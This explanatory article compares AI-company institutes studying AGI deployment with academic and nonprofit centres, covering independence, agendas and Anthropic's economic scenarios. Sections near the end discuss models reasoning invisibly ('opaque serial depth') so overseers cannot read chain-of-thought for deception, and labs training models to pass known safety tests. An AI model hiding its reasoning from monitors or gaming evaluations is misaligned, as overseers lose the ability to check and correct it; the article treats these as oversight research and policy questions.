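# Institutes founded by AI companies to study the deployment of AGI, compared with university and nonprofit centres

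## What a company institute for AGI is

A company institute for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a research or publishing body that an AI developer founds and runs to study what its own technology will do to the economy and society. Two of the leading developers opened one in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced The Anthropic Institute on 11 March, and Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute on 16 September. According to a Financial Times report that CNA summarised the same day, the DeepMind Institute aims to explore the deployment of AGI.

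Anthropic formed its institute from three existing research teams, put its co-founder Jack Clark in charge and brought in several academics. The DeepMind Institute is a lighter organisation, described in its disclaimer as "a platform", where researchers from Google and elsewhere publish essays. Senior figures at the companies that sell the AI run both institutes, though people tend to expect an "institute" to have some distance from commerce.

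### AGI and its deployment

AGI means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) reports that the institute's directors, Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, define it similarly in their launch essay, as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. But the industry has no single accepted definition, and Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind* (2026) called this one especially ambitious. In April 2025, Google used a less demanding definition, describing AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans "at most cognitive tasks" (Google, 2025).

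Forecasts for AGI can differ by years depending on whether it must do what most people can do or everything human minds can do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes the scale used by Legg, Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds can do, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Artificial superintelligence lies beyond that. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Hassabis, a director of the same institute as Legg, also thinks of AGI as the full cognitive range of the brain, but he now expects it within two to three years, several years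 sooner than Legg, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

Some of their own contributors doubt that AGI should be compared to a single brain. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue that AGI may arrive as societies of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. If it does, when one system matches one person matters less than how large numbers of agents and people can work together and who governs them.

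Anthropic does not use the term AGI in its launch statement or research agenda. It uses "extremely powerful AI" and "transformative AI" instead, and neither phrase marks a definite threshold. So the two institutes study overlapping subjects but have not agreed on what kind of AI they are anticipating.

Deployment is the release of an AI system into use and its spread through firms, governments and daily life. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. In its research agenda of 7 May, Anthropic (2026) observed that a small number of companies in a small number of countries develop AI, "but deployment is global". Many of the agenda's questions follow from this. What determines whether a region can get access to AI, and whether it earns anything from it? If three people can do work that once took 300, do firms shrink,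 or do they grow because managers can now centralise knowledge? Could AI companies and governments turn "dials" to speed up or slow down adoption in each sector, much as a central bank moves interest rates?

Nobody can observe the deployment of AGI yet. Legg said at the launch that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently claimed otherwise, CNA reported. Researchers have to work from records of how people use present systems or reason about future ones. Anthropic's economists have a good deal of usage data, while the DeepMind Institute's essays rely more on argument.

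### Deployment research and technical safety research

Technical safety research is the attempt to make a model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic has a separate team for this, and the team's page, *Alignment*, describes the job as understanding the risks of AI models and finding ways to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". Deployment research studies how AI affects people and institutions, including its effects on jobs and law, its misuse, and the ways models and users influence each other after release.

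The two call for different remedies. A model that does exactly what its user asks can still put the user's junior colleagues out of work. Anthropic's agenda raises the related concern that AI may absorb the tasks through which paralegals and junior analysts learn their profession, so a field could lose its supply of experienced people a decade later. No change to the model's training would obviously fix that. Any remedies lie in schooling, tax or employment law, which the lab doesn't control. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) separates the subjects similarly. One of its five "pillars" is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", while the other four concern law, democracy and global stability, prosperity, and the sharing of benefits.

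Both institutes nevertheless do some deployment research and some technical safety research. At the DeepMind Institute, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas evaluate eleven policies for managing the economic disruption that AI might cause, which is deployment research. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan write there about reasoning transparency, which is technical safety. Many current models write out their working in words before they answer (the "chain of thought"), and people can read that working for signs of deception. The more processing a model does without producing steps a person can follow, the harder it is to check what the model is doing. Shah and Dragan suggest tracking how much processing a model can do in this way, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google DeepMind lancia il DeepMind Institute sull'AGI*.

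Anthropic's best-known deployment work is the Economic Index, an ongoing measure of how people use AI tools across countries and sectors. Anthropic's *Economics* presents the index as the basis for the company's research on jobs and growth. The institute's agenda also includes studying how far an AI "constitution", a document that sets out how a model ought to behave, influences the model after release. That requires looking at training as well as use. The overlap between the two seems deliberate, since one of the institute's founding hires, Zoë Hitzig, has the task of connecting its economics work to model training.

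### Three kinds of independence, and agenda-setting

People may mean different things when they call a research body independent, and a body can be independent in some respects but not others.

An institute is structurally independent if it is a separate legal entity and its sponsor cannot appoint or dismiss its leaders. The DeepMind Institute would have a weak claim to this, since all three of its directors hold senior posts at Google or its parent company, Alphabet. In September OpenAI announced a mathematics advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and called it independent (WAM, *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group*, 2026). Whether the group is structurally independent depends on who chooses its members and who can remove them, not on where it meets.

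Researchers are financially independent when their sponsor cannot withdraw funding in response to a finding. Anton Korinek joined Anthropic's economists on leave from a professorship at the University of Virginia. He has some financial independence that a colleague employed only by Anthropic lacks, because he can return to his professorship if the company dislikes his results.

Editorial independence is the power to publish a finding without the sponsor's consent. According to its disclaimer, the DeepMind Institute's essays reflect their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view". The disclaimer does not address whether Google could stop an essay from being published, and the managing editor, Legg, works for Google DeepMind.

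Agenda-setting is the power to decide which questions researchers study. Anthropic drew up its institute's agenda with its own staff and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in electing the company's board and is meant to guard the company's public purpose. Agenda-setting needs separate treatment because the other safeguards don't limit it. An institute could publish every result it obtained and still give a lopsided picture if nobody there studied, say, the prices its owner charges.

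An economist who studies AI and employment from a permanent university post doesn't depend on any company for her job or salary. But if she needs a lab's usage data, and the contract lets the lab veto her paper, she has no editorial independence on that project. The lab also influences her agenda, because she can only study questions the data can answer. By contrast, a company employee with a written right to publish would depend on the company for his income but be free, at least on paper, to decide what he publishes.

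### Four arrangements

Research on the deployment of AGI now happens under roughly four arrangements, which differ in who employs the researcher, who funds the work, and who holds the data.

The Anthropic Institute is in effect a research department inside the company. Its staff work for Anthropic and can use information that, according to Anthropic, only the builders of frontier systems have.

The DeepMind Institute is a company-hosted forum. Google and Google DeepMind supply the site, the directors and many of the writers, but outside researchers may also contribute. In the launch essay, the founders say that the institute's authors "will not always agree" (quoted in Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*).

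Companies also pay outsiders. In July Anthropic committed $200 million to external research on how to prepare society for the economic effects of AI, and published the priorities for that money in Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). Under the wider Anthropic's *Economic Futures program*|

 umbrella, the company also offers research grants, free credits for using its models, and partnerships. The researchers stay at their own institutions, but the company writes the list of topics and chooses whom to fund. The OpenAI Foundation, which is affiliated with OpenAI, has a comparable programme on what it calls AI resilience, where it supports technical ways to reduce the risks of AI.

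Finally, a university centre is a research unit under a university's rules on employment and academic freedom, while an independent nonprofit has its own legal identity and board, and no frontier lab controls it. STABL is a recent example of a nonprofit. Its founders, who introduced it in AI as Normal Technology's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as transformative but think the speed at which people and organisations can change will limit its effects more than model capabilities will. Anthropic's founding statement starts from nearly the opposite expectation, that very powerful AI is coming "far sooner than many think". Researchers with such different starting points will probably pick different questions, even if all are honest.

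### Why the question became pressing in 2026

The labs' stated reason for hurry is that they expect AI to advance quickly. When Anthropic launched its institute, it predicted far more dramatic progress within two years and wrote that its models had begun to speed up AI development itself. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better systems, which build better ones still, perhaps faster than people can supervise. The DeepMind Institute's directors wrote "As we near AGI" and said that present systems fail at some basic tasks but that they "expect those gaps to be closed soon". Earlier in the year, Hassabis had estimated that AGI was three to five years away, and he later shortened that estimate.

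The claims grew bolder in the autumn. In a lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank, Clark said that "the singularity is here", meaning that AI had begun to accelerate scientific discovery, and warned that governments had only a few years to act. He cited an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists in which US output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030, against $30.77 trillion now, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). That would require growth of a little over 9% a year for four years.

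In November the DeepMind Institute published Tim Genewein's essay on what comes after AGI, which IT之家's *成本狂降至 100 万分之一* summarised. Genewein estimates that the effective computing power behind AI has grown at least tenfold a year. He multiplies yearly increases of about 1.5 times in the computation a dollar buys, 3 times in the efficiency of algorithms and 2.5 times in spending. If the trend lasts a decade, a task that costs $1 billion today might cost $1,000. Only the first two factors make a task cheaper, but together they would cut its cost by a factor of 4.5 a year, or about 3.4 million over ten years, so a millionfold fall is consistent with his figures. He also lists what could break the trend, including shortages of data, electricity and chips.

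OpenAI has been more careful about recursive self-improvement (RSI), writing that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In its May agenda, Anthropic claims only "early signs" that AI is contributing to faster AI research, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement because people can still direct the work while the tools make it quicker. But OpenAI evidently takes the prospect seriously, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for limits on how far superintelligent systems may surpass people, as Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reported.

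All these claims come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document with which a company registers to sell shares to the American public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Investors will care a great deal whether its account of rapid progress is right. Outsiders will find that account hard to check because much of the evidence on how fast AI is speeding up AI research consists of labs' internal records. Anthropic has promised that its institute will publish more detail about how the company's own work has sped up, but Anthropic's employees will compile that detail.

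## The case for research inside the lab: The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic argues that hardly anyone else could compile the information the institute gathers. The company had already argued in an essay on AI safety that effective safety research needs close contact with the most advanced systems. In its May agenda, it extended this argument to research on AI's effects on security, the economy and society. On the institute's page, Anthropic invites people to help it "surface what only a frontier lab can see".

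### The argument from proximity

An AI developer has information that outsiders lack, including records of what people ask its models to do and results from testing new models before release. Its employees also get the newest tools first, so changes in office work may appear inside the company before they appear in national statistics. Anthropic wrote in the agenda that it could already see early evidence of software engineering jobs changing radically, and that the institute would try to be "an early warning signal" for disruption elsewhere.

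The speed of AI research is probably the hardest thing to observe from outside a lab. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this in November, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If AI systems begin to improve themselves, the first evidence will be in a lab's internal logs, and a university team that waits for published papers will learn of it late.

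The argument is weaker for research on jobs and growth. Safety researchers study the model itself, which the lab has. Most of AI's economic effects happen in other firms, where Anthropic sees only the use of Claude. For instance, it may be able to tell that an accountant asked Claude to reconcile a ledger, but not whether her employer later let a colleague go. To find that out, economists would need payroll records or household surveys, which governments and employers hold.

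Working inside an AI lab can also distort people's view of AI's economic effects. The economist Ben Moll suspects that AI insiders predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the tech industry to the whole economy, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. Moll thinks industry insiders made the same mistake during Germany's gas crisis in 2022. Anthropic's staff may be experiencing early what office work will become elsewhere, or they may just work at an unusual software company, and they can't find out which by collecting more data from inside Anthropic.

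### Staff and leadership

Field reported in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the institute started with about 30 people. Of its three original teams, the Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI in the real world, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. Anthropic said at the launch that the institute would also start new teams and was already working on forecasts of AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system.

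Jack Clark, who leads the institute as Head of Public Benefit, was previously Anthropic's head of public policy for more than five years. He told Field that he had been thinking about such a role since November, and that in the previous year he had focused more on policy matters, such as California's AI law SB 53, than on AI research and development. The institute launched days after Anthropic sued the US government for designating it a supply-chain risk, a designation that would bar Anthropic's clients from using its technology in their work for the Department of Defense. Clark said the dispute had not directly changed the research agenda.

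Each of the three founding hires has a different role. Matt Botvinick leads the work on AI and the rule of law. He was a senior director of research at Google DeepMind and a professor at Princeton, and then a resident fellow at Yale Law School. Anton Korinek leads the work on how transformative AI could change the nature of economic activity. He sat on Anthropic's economic advisory council before he joined, as Sablik noted when interviewing him for the Richmond Fed. Zoë Hitzig connects the economics research to model training. She left OpenAI after it decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

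Korinek's position shows how hard it can be to separate company from university. *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), the slides for a Bank of England keynote, lists the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute side by side. Korinek adds that the views are his own and that the research behind them came from the university.

In the same announcement, Anthropic expanded its Public Policy team, now under Sarah Heck, and confirmed that it would open an office in Washington. That team works on subjects where the company already has positions, such as export controls, model transparency and protecting households from higher energy bills. In principle, the institute does research and the policy team does advocacy, but their work is connected. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company discusses basic income, sovereign wealth funds and new taxes for a world of very rapid growth, and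 promises to develop its views on them "through The Anthropic Institute".

### Money and legal status

Anthropic has not disclosed what the institute costs. Neither the founding announcement nor the May agenda contains a budget, an endowment or a promise of funding for any fixed period, and neither mentions a separate legal entity or a board. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* calls it an "internal think tank", which seems accurate.

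The institute has no fixed share of Anthropic's computing power. Clark told Field that the company sets aside resources for pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model) and allocates the rest week by week according to "what seems most important", and that he didn't expect conflicts. When Field asked whether Anthropic could afford long-term research while the dispute with the government threatened its revenue, he said he had "no concerns" because the research helps businesses trust the company. He said Anthropic had always seen safety spending as "not a cost center but a profit center".

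Building trust is a sensible reason for a company to keep funding the institute. But the funding then depends on the research continuing to build trust, and a finding that frightened customers might not do that. The institute has no visible financial independence, as defined earlier.

Clark expects the institute's staff to double every year for the foreseeable future, but Anthropic as a whole tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. If both rates continued, the institute's share of the company's staff would fall by a third each year.

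Two later developments could affect the institute's funding. In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund within the company, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reported. Anthropic suggested using the fund for large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, so we can't assume it will serve as the institute's budget. The second development is Anthropic's planned share sale. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that pledges to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think its governance leaves it wide leeway in measuring that good. The pledge covers the company as a whole and gives the institute no rights of its own.

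### The agenda of May 2026

The agenda names only Anthropic's staff and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as having helped to draft it, but Anthropic invites feedback and promises to revise the questions as evidence comes in. Outsiders can also apply for a four-month paid fellowship to work on one or more of the questions with a mentor from the institute.

The first pillar, economic diffusion, builds on the Economic Index. One question is whether AI will follow earlier "general purpose technologies", which spread fastest where profit margins were high and slowest where society would gain more than the buyer did. Another is how to share the gains from AI more widely. A much broader question is what people will do if paid work matters far less in their lives, and what can be learned from past or present populations for whom work was scarce or optional.

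On threats and resilience, the researchers ask whether AI structurally favours the attacker in cybersecurity and biology. They also ask what could serve as the Cold War hotline between Washington and the Kremlin in an AI crisis, when companies might need to reach governments or each other. Because AI capabilities can advance in months while regulators and insurers take years, they ask whether faster defences, such as software that patches itself, can close the gap. The Frontier Red Team handles many of these questions.

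The Societal Impacts team's pillar, "AI systems in the wild", covers what happens to people's beliefs and writing style when a large part of the population consults the same few models, and how to detect a loss of critical thinking in people who defer to AI. Some of the questions are legal. For example, according to the agenda, naval law's rules for abandoned ships may be relevant to AI agents that run without human oversight.

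The last pillar is AI-driven research and development, which Anthropic doesn't assign to any of the three original teams. The questions include how to measure the overall speed of AI research, and which measurements would give early warning of recursive self-improvement. Another is how to test the decisions of lab leaders, boards and governments with a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in AI progress). Anthropic also has an obvious stake in one of the questions, which is whether governments or companies should have the power to slow such an explosion.

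Not all of these questions need to be studied inside a lab. Measuring the speed of AI research requires internal records, and testing whether AI favours attackers is much easier with early access to models. But historians could study societies where work was optional, and maritime lawyers could study abandoned ships, without access to Anthropic. The need for access justifies doing perhaps half the agenda inside the lab. For the rest, the institute offers money, staff and attention, which other organisations could also supply.

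### A study of Anthropic's own workforce

The argument looks strongest in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 16 October 2026), which treats the company as a possible leading indicator for the rest of the economy. The paper combines internal data with 17 employee interviews. Two of its four authors work outside Anthropic, one at MIT and one at the software company Atlassian.

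Junior employees' share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14% after early 2025, and their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, NDTV reported. The total number of technical hires still grew. In an April survey, around a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. By August, AI agents were doing six hours of interactive work for every hour an employee worked.

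As a result, people's attention is now the scarce resource at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement.

The study followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This design is better than comparing enthusiasts with sceptics, although output can also rise over time for other reasons, such as experience. The study also concedes that more code isn't necessarily better code, and that much of the economy couldn't copy Anthropic's practices. Still, no outsider could have done it without the company's cooperation. The results are also awkward for Anthropic in one respect, because they suggest that its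 product makes it harder for young people to get started in the job the product does best.

### The economic scenarios

In September the institute published a working paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Its model calculates growth, wages and unemployment for the whole US economy up to 2030 under different assumptions about AI. The $44 trillion economy that Clark later described at the IMF comes from the paper's extreme scenario.

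In the model, the economy consists of a very large number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. Either labour or capital does each task, whichever is cheaper, and AI counts as capital. The tasks are complements, with the elasticity of substitution set at 0.5, so firms still need the other tasks when one becomes cheap, and the slow tasks limit total output. Only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) are exposed to AI. People who lose these jobs have to search for work, mostly in non-cognitive occupations, and unemployment rises while they search.

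Each scenario starts with the share of tasks that AI can affect by 2030 and the share of those for which people actually use it. In the modest scenario both are 20%, so AI is involved in 4% of tasks. In the extreme scenario they are 50% and 60%, which makes 30%. The authors also assume how much more productive AI makes each task, how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, how many new tasks it creates for people, and how hard it is to change occupation. These are the results that Korinek and colleagues report for 2030:

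| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

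In the extreme scenario, the economy is much richer, but total labour income is only 0.5% higher than it would be without AI. Income from capital is 81% higher.

A reader can nearly reproduce the model's productivity results by hand. Multiplying the share of tasks involving AI by the gain per task (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 in logarithms) and by labour's 60% share of income gives productivity increases of about 0.7%, 3.2% and 14.4%, against 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% in the paper. Most of the remaining rise in GDP comes from extra investment. The output figures therefore depend heavily on what the authors assume about 2030, which nobody inside or outside a lab can observe yet. The authors are open about this and attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

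The model relies fairly little on Anthropic's private data. Records of Claude use provide the estimate that AI could affect about 14% of tasks in mid-2026, and they suggest how often people hand over a whole task instead of working with Claude. The estimate of how widely people use AI draws on a Census Bureau survey, and nearly all the labour market figures come from public statistics. A university team could probably have built much of the same model.

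The model's results on research fit worst with Anthropic's public message. The company says that its improvements compound, but in the model AI barely speeds up the growth of new ideas before 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. The paper calls this a likely lower bound because the model omits some of the ways in which research and automation feed each other. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which introduces an interactive version of the model, says that the extreme scenario would likely require self-improving AI. Self-improvement is therefore a reason to assume very capable AI in 2030 rather than something the model produces.

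Eighteen economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on an early draft, and Anthropic listed the criticisms it had not yet resolved. Some reviewers doubted that the exposed occupations will shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Nolan reported that Moll, who was one of the reviewers, and Alex Imas have since dismissed predictions of double-digit growth within a decade. Moll argues that such growth would require five conditions, including automation spreading faster than ever before and enough demand to absorb the extra output. The model can't test the demand condition because it leaves out whether anyone can afford to buy what the economy produces.

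Korinek said the next year or two would show how quickly AI's capabilities and use are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

### Two surveys and a review

For the same paper, the economists commissioned a representative survey of 10,980 American adults in August. They fed the median answers into the model and got a result close to the substantial scenario. Answers varied widely, with about 30% of respondents expecting AI to save no time on a task that suits it and 49% expecting it to cut the time by at least half. Anyone who can pay a polling firm can run a survey like this.

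Only Anthropic could have invited the users of Claude.ai to describe what they want from AI. Nearly 81,000 took part in what Anthropic calls the largest and most multilingual qualitative study of its kind. According to Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, they came from 159 countries, and many said they wanted more time for life outside work. But the study included only Claude users who chose to answer, so it missed people who avoid AI, or who lost a job to it and never opened an account. The results came out on 18 March, a week after the institute's launch, so most of the work must have been done before the institute launched.

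The review of worker retraining is useful, but it needed no privileged data, and a university economist with the same studies could have done it. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff examined whether retraining would help if AI caused large job losses. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* describes retraining as the most popular policy response. According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff drew on 56 randomised studies and used Claude to extract the details of each. The 122-page report covers stand-alone training programmes but not apprenticeships or vocational tracks in high schools, so it can't show whether those would do better.

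### Whose name is on the work

Most of this research does not carry the institute's name. The scenarios paper is an Anthropic Institute working paper, and its interactive version is on the institute's part of the website, but Anthropic credits its "Economics team" there. Anthropic presents the retraining review as Economic Research and files the workforce study under "Economics". The survey of Claude users is on the Societal Impacts team's page. The December version of Anthropic's *Research* page still listed the three founding teams separately, with 28 posts for Economics, 39 for the Frontier Red Team and 30 for Societal Impacts. Clark was still leading the institute in September, according to Nolan.

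This makes the institute hard to judge, because anyone who wants to know how often it publishes findings that embarrass Anthropic would first have to decide which findings are the institute's. The problem may be only a matter of labels, since the institute was formed by merging working teams that had their own reputations.

### Reporting to the company it studies

One objection is that the institute's researchers work for the company they study. Field asked Clark what would happen if they found something that made Anthropic look bad. He replied that the co-founders have "similar values" about public disclosure, and that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. He and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also agreed the week before that transparency mattered even when it caused bad publicity.

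Clark may well be sincere, but he is describing what a few people currently believe, and he didn't point to a rule that would let a researcher publish over the company's objection. He also co-founded Anthropic and heads the institute, so he is on both sides of the arrangement, and Anthropic credits him with having "provided direction throughout" the scenarios project. The paper carries the usual disclaimer that its views belong to its authors, which mainly distances Anthropic from its economists' opinions and does less to protect the economists from the company.

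In the founding announcement, Anthropic promised that the institute would report candidly on what it learned and called it a "two-way street". The institute is to talk with workers and industries facing displacement, and with communities that are unsure how to respond. What they say should influence what it studies and how the company acts. This could make the research better, because a paralegal who has lost her job knows things that usage data can't show. Listening to more people widens the range of questions, but it doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic still decides what gets published.

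Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that the analyses labs publish "often answer the lab's questions" instead of those that outside researchers would ask, and describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. Anthropic also let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data and interview staff about the speed of the company's research. METR reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders can therefore sometimes use inside information without becoming employees, so the benefits of proximity are a stronger argument for giving outsiders access than for having an in-house institute.

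The METR report also shows the limits of Anthropic's candour, because the company redacted much of it. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said details of what is speeding up the research are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons would apply to anything the institute writes on the subject, including the detailed account of Anthropic's own acceleration that it promised in May.

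## The case for a forum hosted by the company: the DeepMind Institute

The founders of the DeepMind Institute base their case on the need for debate, and put much less emphasis on private data than Anthropic does. According to Curi, Hassabis, Manyika and Legg wrote in the launch essay that "broad-based intellectual discussion and debate are required" before society can agree on how to handle AGI. They expect the institute's authors to disagree, and also to "change their minds, as more data and information comes to light".

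The founders' argument is roughly that AGI is near and that its effects will spread far beyond computing, into work, creativity and people's idea of what it means to be human. Engineers can't settle these matters alone, so the founders also want answers from the social sciences, the humanities, the arts and governments, according to Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026). Because nobody has those answers yet, they think a lab should bring informed people together, let them disagree in public, and present their research in a way ordinary readers can follow.

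Society may well need a debate about AGI, but that doesn't mean an AI developer should host it. Universities, journals and newspapers already hold debates, and they don't sell AI. The DeepMind Institute's home page suggests one reason for a company to host the debate with its slogan, "Bold thinking on AGI from the lab that pioneered the field." People who build these systems know things about them that a newspaper columnist doesn't. An essay by Hassabis, who has a Nobel Prize, will also get more attention than the same essay by a lecturer, and a website can publish it in days, while an academic journal might take a year.

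Those are good reasons for the lab's researchers to join the debate. But they could do that on someone else's platform, and hosting the debate also lets Google choose who else takes part.

The institute so far consists of a website with about nine essays, but its founders have broad ambitions. Manyika told Curi that "Humanity has to be a part of this" and that he didn't see how countries could handle AI safety one at a time. Legg made a similar point about science, saying that it advances through a global community no matter where a breakthrough happens.

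### How the institute works

Constantin reported that Hassabis, who directs the institute, also chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of Alphabet, and that Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. Legg, as managing editor, presumably makes the final decision on what the institute publishes. Google DeepMind lists the institute in its website menu, near the company's podcast and education programme.

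In the disclaimer, the founders describe the institute as a platform "started by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind". They call its pieces "conversation starters" and ask readers not to treat them as Google's official view. A conversation starter has to meet a lower standard than a research paper. Anthropic's economists published a model with its assumptions and a list of unresolved criticisms, but nobody at the DeepMind Institute has promised to do as much.

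The home page doesn't give the institute's staff numbers, budget or legal status. It also doesn't mention an editorial board, peer review, how outsiders could submit essays, or whether Google pays authors. Its "About" link leads to the launch essay instead of a page of rules. Curi's report on the launch doesn't include these details either.

The lack of a published budget matters less here than it does for Anthropic's institute, which has a growing research staff, because a handful of essays costs very little to publish. The lack of published submission rules is more serious, because people can't judge how open a forum is without knowing how to get into it. Information about payment matters too, since readers may want to know whether an outside author took a fee from Google.

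The company disclosed more about an earlier body, which it set up while also seeking more independence from Google. DeepMind (2017) announced DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit that planned to conduct and fund interdisciplinary research. Outside fellows, whom DeepMind described as "independent thinkers", would advise the unit, and DeepMind drew up principles with them and other academics. The home page of the 2026 institute lists no outside advisers and no such principles.

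### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, wrote the most technical of the launch essays. They want people to remain able to read a model's chain of thought.

This ability is at risk because it depends on how standard language models work. A standard model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers to produce a word or part of a word. If a problem needs more sequential steps than there are layers, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through text, where people can watch it. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* explained that Shah and Dragan use the term "opaque serial depth" for the amount of sequential computation a model can do without leaving a readable trace.

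Some newer designs increase this depth with a method called recurrent depth, in which a model sends information through the same layers several times before writing each word. Mint's *Caution* compares this to an assembly line where a few workstations handle the same product repeatedly. A model with 100 layers can take about 100 steps in a row between one written word and the next, or about 1,000 if it loops through its layers ten times. Reasoning that would once have filled several readable lines might then never appear in words.

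Shah and Dragan think this loss of transparency is avoidable. They suggest that developers and regulators could limit opaque serial depth directly, or that regulators could allow less transparent systems if developers first show that people can monitor them equally well. The second option leaves engineers more freedom, but it requires a reliable way to measure how well people can monitor a model.

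Later evidence from OpenAI supports their view that developers have a choice. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI's researchers studied its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that the decline in readable reasoning came partly from design decisions, training methods and attempts to save computing power. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to check but uses more computation. Companies can apparently keep reasoning readable if they are willing to use that extra computation. But a written chain of thought doesn't always include everything that went into an answer, so a limit on opaque depth would not guarantee that people see a model's whole plan.

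Shah and Dragan argue against a commercial interest of their employer, because a binding limit would restrict Google's own engineers. But the company under criticism at the time was OpenAI. About two weeks before the institute opened, OpenAI had launched Astra, which reportedly uses recurrent depth, and had admitted that its ability to monitor the model had "decreased", according to Mint. OpenAI has reportedly limited the method so that its researchers can still follow the chain of thought. Google would be giving up a future option, while OpenAI would have to change a product already on sale. Google's management could easily accept such a limit, so the essay is weak evidence that the institute would publish something management disliked.

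### A body to test models before release

Hassabis contributed a plan for regulation, which he had posted on X before the institute existed. He proposes a US-led standards body that would test the most advanced models before companies release them.

He doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself, but thinks an ordinary government agency would be too slow and lack the right resources. His model is FINRA, which oversees American brokers. CzechCrunch's *Vytvořili jsme zázračný způsob, jak přimět myslet písek* explained that the financial industry largely funds FINRA and the state delegates powers to it. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved useful, passing them could become a condition for deploying a frontier model in the United States.

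The body would at first design its tests in consultation with AI companies, and would later write its own and keep them secret, according to Cadena 3. Hassabis calls these "held-out" tests. Secrecy matters because a lab that knows the questions can train a model to pass them without making the model any safer.

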